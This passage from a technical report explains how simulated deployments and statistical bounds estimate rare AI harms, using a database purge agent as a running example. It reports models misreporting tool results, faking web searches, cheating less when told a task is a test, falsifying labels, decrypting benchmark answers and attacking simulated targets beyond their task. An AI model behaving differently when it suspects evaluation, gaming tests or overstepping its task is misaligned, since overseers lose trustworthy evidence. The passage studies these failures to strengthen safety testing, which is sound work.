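−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score was better. The simulation scored better than the simple forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test).

The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. However, a developer does not know before a release which behaviours' rates will change that much.

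The simulation did better against the rates that Williams and colleagues derived from Challenging Prompts, outperforming them on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
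|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misreporting of tool results would triple. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model pretends to have searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

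The error is too large to be due to chance. The forecast used prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, for which the study had about 200,000 conversations. That many responses would include about 70 cases of calculator hacking at the real rate, but only about three at the forecast rate.

The purge company's tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000 equals 10 per 100,000, which is within the range of these forecasts. If a developer had approved GPT-5.4 for every behaviour with a forecast below that rate, six of the 20 behaviours would have passed. Two of those six had real rates above the limit. One was only slightly above it, at 12.3 per 100,000, and the other, calculator hacking, was at 35.2. A forecast just under the tolerated rate is therefore weak grounds for approval, even when the simulation contains enough cases to estimate the rate directly.

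The average score also gives little weight to rare behaviours. Invented facts shifted the comparison with the simple forecast about 73 times as much as extremism did, even though the forecast for extremism was off by a larger factor.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users send different messages after the release, or because the simulation does not reproduce how the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with a third measurement. After the release, they had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations, but in the simulation. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this new simulation and R the real rate. Then

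F/R = (F/S) × (S/R).

F and S differ only in the prefixes, so F/S gives the error from changed conversations. S and R use conversations from the same period, so S/R gives the error from the simulated environment. These errors can cancel. For example, if F/S is 0.5 and S/R is 2, the forecast F equals R even though each error is a factor of two.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software than real users are served by, a difference they have since removed.

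The company can measure this kind of error before it approves a new plan by replaying its existing purge plan in simulation, on databases the plan has already processed, and comparing the results with the real logs. Since the plan and the databases are the same, any systematic difference must come from the simulation.

Changes in use are harder to control. For the typical behaviour, the real rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations. A company that has just signed up a new type of client has a similar problem, because last year's purges did not include that client's databases.

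Public data can partly replace a developer's own. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Failures too rare to appear

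Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and raising that chance to 95% would require about 30 million conversations. Sample size also limited the WildChat test. OpenAI notes in a companion post that a behaviour must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the test's sample.

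Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reach rarer failures, but add that even this may not work for failures that arise from a new ability. Suppose the purge agent gains a tool for merging duplicate customers, and the tool occasionally merges the records of two different people and deletes one of them. The agent may never use the tool in runs based on old requests, in which case reweighting those runs would not reveal the loss.

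### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent that acts through tools is harder to replay than a chat model, because its next step depends on what the tools return. Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to an agent. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4 and the new one on GPT-5.5. A separate GPT-5.4 model imitated the tools, with four aids:

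- the original run, so that it could return the same result to an identical command and reproduce events such as a service failure
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could execute commands that needed no network
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers asked another model, the judge, to tell the real ending of a task from a simulated one. Without the four aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers used agents to improve the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn, over eight rounds, so the result was not simply due to a weak judge.

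This is good evidence that typical simulated runs look real, but almost no evidence about rare errors. Suppose the simulator goes wrong in one run out of 10,000, and the judge notices every time. The share of comparisons in which the judge picks the simulated run as real would fall by only 0.005 percentage points. Even with 120,000 comparisons, chance alone would typically move that share by about 0.14 points. The next section uses this kind of test to put an upper limit on the overall distance between simulation and reality.

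The aids also help least when a new agent does something the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. If the old purge agent never touched the backups, its records contain no example of what happens when an agent deletes one.

As a further check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misaligned behaviour in the replays were close to those in real use, just about within the margin of error.

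OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method on 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both models ran in the same simulation, so an error that multiplied both rates equally would not change the ratio between them, but it would make Astra's absolute rate of about 1 in 1,600 wrong. The judge chose Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, so these simulations were somewhat easier to recognise than the earlier ones.

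The monitor flagged no actions by either model at the highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the runs are independent and the monitor misses nothing, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 for the rate of such actions in simulation.

### What paired tests of robots, cars and simulated users can confirm

Simulation is easiest to compare with reality for common outcomes. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot arm will pick up an object 90% of the time, and the real arm succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts. The observed rate matches the prediction exactly, but the 95% interval for the real success rate runs from 78% to 97%. If the arm broke nothing in those 50 attempts, the upper bound on its real breakage rate would be 5.8%. The attempts therefore give reasonable support to the predicted success rate, but they would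 hardly test a prediction that the arm breaks something once in 10,000 attempts.

Driving has the same problem on a larger scale. To confirm a simulator's forecast that a fleet causes no more deaths than human drivers, a developer would need at least the 275 million real miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Injuries are more common, so the developer could check a forecast of injuries much sooner. But a simulator that predicts minor collisions accurately can still be wrong about deaths if deaths have different causes.

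Simulated users add another difficulty because people react to what a model does. Williams and colleagues avoided simulating users by keeping the real messages and generating only one response, so their method cannot show how a user would have replied to the new model. OpenAI does use simulated users in some tests of GPT-6 Astra, including long conversations about mental health. It designs these users to be difficult and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. Nobody can convert them into rates for ordinary use without comparable real conversations.

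To directly measure a loss rate of 1 in 10,000 for the purge plan with a relative error of 50%, the company would need about 40,000 real purges. These would take four years and cause about four irreversible losses.

The company can compare milder outcomes much sooner. In the earlier example with four steps to a loss, the plan selected an active customer's record in a tenth of runs. If 3,000 simulated purges and 3,000 real ones each contained about 300 such selections, the company could compare the two rates to within about 15%. Close agreement would be evidence that the simulation reproduces the first step accurately, but not that the simulated backups fail as often as the real ones.

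### Whether models can tell a simulation from real use

An agent might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability or tendency to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. Researchers can count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, or ask it to sort tests from real use.

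Williams and colleagues used both kinds of measure on GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations as real or tests. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor its answer.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Conventional evaluations |
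|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The conventional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

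The similar figures for real and simulated conversations are encouraging but fairly narrow evidence, because GPT-5.2 classified each conversation separately as a test or not. A model that looked for specific signs of replay, such as an out-of-date conversation or an oddly regular tool result, might distinguish simulated conversations from real ones more accurately.

Evaluation awareness can also rise with a new model. In the simulation of GPT-6 Astra's coding work, the monitor found it in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but several models had produced that traffic, so OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative about realism. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, though the models may have had suspicions they did not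 express in their reasoning.

### How recognising a test breaks the inference

Let h be the harm rate that a plan would have if the agent never suspected a test. Suppose that suspicion always prevents the harm. Among the runs that would otherwise be harmful, let a be the share in which the agent suspects a test in simulation, and b the share in which it does so in real use. The simulated harm rate is h × (1 − a) and the real one is h × (1 − b), so

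real harm rate = simulated harm rate × (1 − b)/(1 − a).

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the simulated rate is about 1 in 1,000. If a is 5.1% and b is 5.4%, the bound on the real rate is almost the same. If a is 99%, as it might be with a conventional test, the bound on the real rate rises to more than 9%. To bring that bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 2.8 million clean runs, compared with the 29,956 needed to bound the simulated rate at the same level.

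The formula needs the rate of suspicion among dangerous runs, which may differ from the average because dangerous runs may look more like tests than ordinary ones do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that high-stakes tasks can arouse suspicion by themselves, because developers probably do not yet use models for them. Suppose the purge agent rarely suspects a test overall, but when it is about to delete an entire database, it suspects one 90% of the time in simulation and 50% of the time in real use. The real rate of this harm is then five times the simulated rate, so 3,000 clean runs support a bound of only about 1 in 200.

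Simulation can also exaggerate harm, because an agent that believes nothing is real may be more careless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the task and attacked targets on the simulated internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet determine how much this influenced its actions. According to OpenAI's card, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task in earlier security incidents.

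### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can test for this effect by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also discussed an experiment in which Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity that had become stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training, several of them associated with fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more often. This supports a causal effect of test awareness on behaviour, although suppressing a pattern may change more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

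A simpler experiment changes only the instructions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a short study that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task on which they could cheat. One version began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. A developer who had found that such a line barely affected Fable 5.1 could not have assumed the same of Fable 5.2. The result comes from a single task, which peralice chose because it had shown the most telling change in earlier work.

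*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose improved their results substantially, while telling them a wrong purpose worsened their results substantially. The gap between test and real results was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

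These findings can be consistent. An agent that wrongly thinks a test measures persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect in real use, while one that guesses the test is about safety might behave unusually well. The purge company therefore cannot assume that its simulation errs on the safe side, because the direction of the error may depend on what the agent thinks the company wants to see.

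Models that recognise a test can also use that knowledge to score well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Why low awareness is hard to establish

Telling the agent that it is in real use may not convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that such instructions did not reliably persuade models that they were dealing with real users. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the models' estimates of how likely they were to be in a test by 13% to 27%, regardless of the instructions.

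The exact wording matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that produces a particular marker when it appears to be in a test. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also test a deployed model.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough either, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it otherwise would. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), detecting a test, acting on that detection and having an internal signal that researchers can manipulate may be partly independent of each other.

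Anthropic therefore also looks at internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses its results for Claude Mythos 5.2, where a judge found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the measured rates of misbehaviour.

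Outside evaluators have sometimes declined to draw conclusions about a model's alignment from their tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one that would not issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which would normally be enough data to estimate a rate of about 1 in 600. But across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

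The company has an advantage over these evaluators because purges are routine, so it can start its simulations from real requests and databases. It can also run two matched sets of simulations and tell the agent in only one set that the run is a test. Losses would be too rare to compare, but the company could compare how often the agent selects an active customer's record. A clear difference would show that the agent's behaviour depends on what it believes about the run. If there were no difference, the agent might behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it might have suspected a test in both sets.

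## Adding the simulator's error to the bound

The company's 3,000 clean runs put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the simulated harm rate. To make a claim about real purges, the company also needs a limit on how much the differences between simulation and real use could together raise the harm rate.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any one event. Here one distribution describes complete simulated runs and the other describes complete real runs. If the distance between them is d, no event can be more than d more probable in real use than in simulation. Harm is one such event, so

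real harm rate ≤ simulated harm rate + d.

More simulated runs reduce only the first term. The table shows the bound on the real harm rate for two values of d. The company tolerates a rate of up to 0.01%.

| Clean simulated runs | Bound on simulated rate | Bound on real rate if d is 1% | Bound on real rate if d is 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.105% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.015% |
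| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% | 0.0051% |

If d is 1%, no amount of simulation brings the bound below 100 losses a year. If d is 0.005%, about 60,000 clean runs are enough.

Vincent and colleagues include a correction of this kind in their test for robot policies. The tester chooses α, the most by which the real failure rate might exceed the simulated one, and adds it to the bound. A simulator that overstates the failure rate does not invalidate an upper bound, so α only has to cover understatement. To check the correction, they changed how much a simulated four-legged robot's starting position varied. Whenever the change raised the failure rate by no more than α, the bound held with at least the stated confidence. They suggest choosing α from past experience or from a comparison of simulated and real runs. The company would need an α below 1 in 10,000, and a comparison of only a few runs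 cannot measure a difference that small.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) works through such a comparison for driverless cars. In its illustration, 17 of 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%, and the simulator passes only after the tester improves it. More data reduces the chance error in both samples but not the simulator's bias.

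The tester then makes 50,000 simulated runs and obtains a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated rate. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with a real rate from about 1.8% to 5%.

### How step errors accumulate

Testers can often measure a simulator's error more easily for one step than for a whole run. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next response is at most ε. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the two distributions, which is the probability they have in common. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps

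d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^t.

For a step error of 0.001 and a purge of 50 steps, this gives 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. The real harm rate can be this high. Suppose the real database has a 1 in 1,000 chance before each step of entering a state in which the purge always destroys live records, and the simulator omits this state. Then 4.9% of real runs cause a loss, even though every simulated run is clean.

An older result, the simulation lemma, in effect adds up the step errors. For 50 steps this gives 5%, which is close enough to the exact formula's result, but for 2,000 steps it gives a meaningless 200%, compared with 86% from the exact formula.

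To keep d at 1 in 10,000 over 50 steps, the company would need a step error of about 1 in 500,000. Even that would leave no room for harm in simulation. The step error also has to stay within this limit in every situation the plan reaches, not just on average over past purges, because a new plan may issue commands that the simulator handles badly.

### Limiting the probability ratio

The total variation bound is weak for rare harms because a small d still allows all of the difference to consist of extra harm. A limit on ratios avoids this. For each possible run, let w be its real probability divided by its simulated probability. If w is at most c for every harmful run, then adding up the probabilities of all harmful runs gives

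real harm rate ≤ c × simulated harm rate.

Now more simulation reduces the whole bound. If c is 3, the company needs about 90,000 clean runs, three times as many as with a perfect simulator.

This is a strong assumption. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) consider it untenable in many cases, because the probability of extreme events may fall more slowly in reality than in a model. Their example is a model fitted to the failure times of 124 batteries, which include very few unusually early failures. They therefore use measures that average the ratio instead of capping it.

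The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of ln w over real runs. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. A divergence of 0.01 nats sounds small, since it means that a typical real run is only about 1% more probable in reality than in simulation. If the divergence is K, the simulated harm rate p and the real harm rate q must satisfy

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

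If the simulated rate of harm p is 1 in 10,000 and K is 0.01, the real rate q can be as high as 0.38%, about 38 times p. K can be this small despite that gap because it is an average over real runs, 99.6% of which are harmless and nearly as probable in simulation.

Rényi divergences give more weight to runs with large ratios. The tester chooses an order α above 1 and averages w^α over simulated runs. If this average is M (the divergence is a rescaled logarithm of M), then

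real harm rate ≤ (simulated harm rate)^(1 − 1/α) × M^(1/α).

A limit on M excludes large ratios among harmful runs more strictly at higher orders. Suppose that harmful runs make up 1 in 10,000 simulated runs and are 38 times as probable in reality as in simulation. They add 0.14 to the average of w², but about 600 billion to the average of w^10. As α grows, the bound approaches the one given by a cap on w.

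| What the company assumes | Bound on real rate if simulated rate is 1 in 10,000 | Clean simulated runs needed to support a real rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 1.01% | impossible |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence at most 0.01 nats | 0.38% | about 2 × 10^48 |
| Average of w² at most 2 | 1.4% | 600 million |
| Average of w^10 at most 2 | 0.027% | 90,000 |
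| w at most 2 for every harmful run | 0.02% | 60,000 |

Birrell and colleagues found that the Kullback-Leibler bound is tighter for common events and the Rényi bound is tighter for sufficiently rare ones. The second and third rows of the table show the same pattern. At a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000, the Kullback-Leibler bound is lower, but at 1 in a million it is 0.16%, compared with 0.14% for the bound from the average of w². A tester who can justify both assumptions can calculate both bounds and use the lower one. The Rényi approach goes back to *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013), which addressed rare events under modelling errors.

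Rényi divergences are most useful when the tester knows which part of the simulator might be wrong. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) bounds how much a small change in a model's settings can alter the probability of any event of a given rarity. Suppose the simulator draws a delay from a bell curve whose average is wrong by a hundredth of a standard deviation. For events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the paper's formula limits the change in that probability to 4.3%, while the standard sensitivity bound allows a change of about 100%, which is too large to be useful. The same calculation covers every event that rare, including harms that nobody has listed.

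The cap, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the averages of w^α give no bound if the simulator leaves out a cause of harm entirely. In the earlier example of the invoices that only the real database deletes, the harmful run has a simulated probability of zero, so w is infinite. The total variation bound still works, but only if d includes the probability of losing invoices.

### What a judge's accuracy shows about the distance

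A tester might hope to measure d by asking a judge, which can be a person or a model, to tell real runs from simulated ones. Suppose the judge sees one run at a time, and that half are real. The best possible judge answers "real" whenever a run is more probable in reality than in simulation, and is right with probability

1/2 + d/2.

No judge can do better, so an accuracy of 60% proves that d is at least 20%, apart from sampling error. A low accuracy proves much less, because a better judge might have detected a difference this one missed.

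In OpenAI's tests of replayed coding tasks, the judge was right 57.4% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. With two runs to compare, accuracy can be at most 1/2 + d − d²/2, so d must be at least about 8%. In the earlier test with GPT-5.5, the judge was right 50.5% of the time. That result means d was at most about 1% only if no judge could have done better. Even 1% is 100 times the company's tolerated rate.

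An error in 1 run out of 10,000 would barely change even a perfect judge's accuracy, and detecting the change would take hundreds of millions of judgements.

A successful judge does not prove that the simulator is unsafe. If every simulated response has a slightly wrong date format, a judge can identify every simulated run and d is 1, even though the two harm rates may be equal. The company should find out what difference the judge noticed and whether that difference could affect the records.

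Zhao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about comparing failure rates. A mismatch is good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample is unrepresentative, but a match does not prove that the simulator is accurate. When failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that never produces a failure will match it perfectly.

### The limit from paired runs

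The company can test the simulator more directly by running the same purge on the same database once in simulation and once for real. Call it a miss if the real run causes harm and the simulated run does not. Every harmful real run either is a miss or has a harmful simulated partner, so

real harm rate ≤ simulated harm rate + miss rate.

Wrong date formats and other differences that do not affect harm do not count toward this bound, but measuring how often the simulator misses harm requires real runs. If 300 pairs contain no miss, the zero-failure formula bounds the miss rate at about 1%. The total bound is then about 1.1% with 3,000 clean simulated runs, and still about 1% with a billion runs.

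To bring the bound on the miss rate down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 29,956 pairs without a miss. At 10,000 purges a year, collecting them would take about three years, and a plan at exactly the tolerated rate would cause about three losses in that time. If none of those real runs caused harm, they would support the company's claim without any simulation.

As with the grader's recall, the company has to split the 5% risk of error between the two bounds. If each held with 95% confidence, both would hold together with only 90% confidence in the worst case. With 3,000 simulated runs and 300 pairs, an equal split raises the total from 1.1% to about 1.3%. It is better to assign most of the 5% to the miss rate, because simulated runs are easy to add. With 4.5% for the miss rate, 0.5% for the simulated rate and a million clean simulated runs, the total is 1.03%.

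If none of the 300 real runs causes harm, those runs alone give a bound of 0.99%, so adding the simulation has made the bound slightly worse. Pairing helps when harm is common enough to occur in the real runs. If six of the 300 cause harm, the bound from the real runs alone is about 3.9%. If the simulator predicted all six, and a very large number of simulated runs gives a harm rate of 2%, the bound falls to about 3%.

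A simulator can have misses even when its loss rate is correct. Suppose a purge loses records only when a query times out at a certain moment, which happens by chance once in 20,000 runs, and the simulator reproduces this rate exactly. The timeout will almost never occur in both runs of a pair, so nearly every real loss counts as a miss. The bound is then about 1 in 10,000 at best, twice the true rate.

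*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, recommends validating simulated evaluations against paired real outcomes. It describes one study that used over 1,600 real trials to check a video model's predictions about robots. The trials covered eight versions of a policy, or about 200 per version if divided evenly. Even with no misses, 200 trials would only bound that version's miss rate at 1.5%.

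### Combining many simulated runs with few real ones

Roboticists have developed estimators that use simulation to reduce the number of real trials. In prediction-powered inference, the tester averages the outcomes of many simulated runs and corrects the result using the pairs:

estimate = (average simulated outcome) + (average of real outcome − simulated outcome over the pairs).

The second term, called the rectifier, removes the simulator's bias on average. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used this method to test how well a robot arm picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each estimate used 60 pairs. In one test, adding 700 simulated runs narrowed the 90% interval for the robot's average score from 0.187 to 0.16.

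The interval cannot become narrower than the rectifier's interval, which depends on the pairs. Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated runs to 50,000, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

Control variates are a closely related method. The tester starts with the average real outcome and adjusts it according to whether the paired simulations happened to go better or worse than simulations in general:

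estimate = (average real outcome) + β × (average simulated outcome in the extra runs − average simulated outcome in the pairs).

With the best choice of β, n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the variance is

(variance of real outcomes / n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. As k grows, the factor in square brackets falls towards 1 − ρ² and no further. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tested this method on driverless cars and a four-legged robot.

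| Test | Source | Real runs | Correlation | Saving in real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, policy trained for one task | Badithela and colleagues | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | Badithela and colleagues | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Robot arm, general policy, three starting positions | Badithela and colleagues | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Cars at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | Luo and colleagues | 138 | 0.995 | 83% (138 runs instead of 807) |
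| Four-legged robot, error in following a set speed | Luo and colleagues | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training the model used up some of the pairs.

All these outcomes vary in nearly every batch of trials. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages, and they leave safety measures based on rare extremes to future work.

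### Why the savings disappear for rare harms

If the company has 300 clean pairs, no outcome varies, so it cannot calculate the correlation. A control-variate interval also has zero width, like the textbook interval for a clean record. Badithela and colleagues warn that control-variate intervals are not guaranteed to hold for small samples, and their experiments suggest that adding simulated runs can make these intervals less reliable. Their own intervals remain valid, but with 300 clean pairs the rectifier could still be about 1%.

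If the company had enough harmful runs to measure the correlation, it could work out the possible saving. For rare harms, ρ² is approximately

(share of real harms that the paired simulation predicts) × (share of simulated harms that also happen in the real run).

These two shares are the simulator's recall and precision. If both are 50%, ρ² is 0.25 and the saving is at most 25%. If both are 90%, the saving is at most 81%. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gives the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, without control variates, as about 400 divided by the event's probability. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 4 million real purges. An 81% saving reduces this to 760,000, or 76 years of the company's purges.

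A different method uses simulators only to decide how to bet. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, test each possible failure rate μ by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against it. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators determines the stake λ. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the gambler's money is multiplied by

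1 + λ × (y − μ).

If μ is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore reject any value of μ for which the gambler reaches 20 units. The method is valid with any simulators, because only real outcomes change the gambler's money, and bad simulators just lead to poor bets. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, its intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than other methods', and 32.3% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

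When no real run fails, even a perfect simulator cannot improve on the zero-failure formula. The gambler must not be able to lose everything on one trial, so a bet on success can multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − μ). After n clean trials, the gambler has at most 1/(1 − μ)^n times the starting money. This factor reaches 20 only when (1 − μ)^n falls to 5%, which is the equation behind the rule of three, so 300 clean real runs still give a bound of about 1%.

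### Using assumptions about the system

The limit from paired runs assumes that the company knows nothing about why simulation and reality might differ. Knowledge of the system can reduce the number of real runs needed. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a bound on the simulator's error that covers every state of a system, including untested ones. The bound depends on constants that limit how sharply behaviour can change from one state to the next.

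Such limits are plausible for many machines, but a database can behave quite differently when a single date is blank. The bound also concerns the average next state, which a rare failure hardly affects. For the purge, it is more suitable to assume that the same software does the same thing in the same state. If the simulation runs the real database software, differences can come only from the starting data, timing, configuration, outside services and the agent's behaviour.

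### Testing components separately

The company can test some of these parts without running a real purge. It can restore backups to a spare machine or send test records to the archive service hundreds of thousands of times. For systems that use a world model, testers can divide up such tests using the six stages in the survey by Wang and colleagues: collecting observations, tracking the state, predicting what will happen, choosing a plan, carrying it out, and learning from the result.

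If a harmful difference between simulation and reality requires an error in at least one component, the overall miss rate is at most the sum of the components' error rates. With five components, an error rate of at most 1 in 50,000 for each would keep the total to at most 1 in 10,000. To have 95% confidence in all five bounds, the company would need 99% confidence in each, which takes about 230,000 tests per component without an error. The company would still have to add the simulated harm rate to this total.

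The tests must reproduce the conditions of a real purge, and they can miss failures that arise when components interact. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its world model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. Testing the brakes alone might not reveal this problem.

### Harmless real probes

Real runs of an existing plan can provide evidence about a new one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, train a new policy in simulation but test it using only real runs of an older policy already known to be safe. They weight each real run by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to choose the same actions, as in importance sampling. The simulator's quality affects how much real data the test needs, but not whether its guarantee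 holds.

The guarantee requires a known cap on the weights. If the cap is too low, the method trims the largest weights and can make the new policy look safer than it is. The cap also determines how many records the company needs when harm is rare. If the new purge plan is at most five times as likely as the old one to produce any given sequence of actions, the company needs about 150,000 clean purges with the old plan, or 15 years of records. If the new plan differs only slightly from the old one, the company needs little more than the usual 30,000. As with replay, old purges give no evidence about actions that only the new plan takes.

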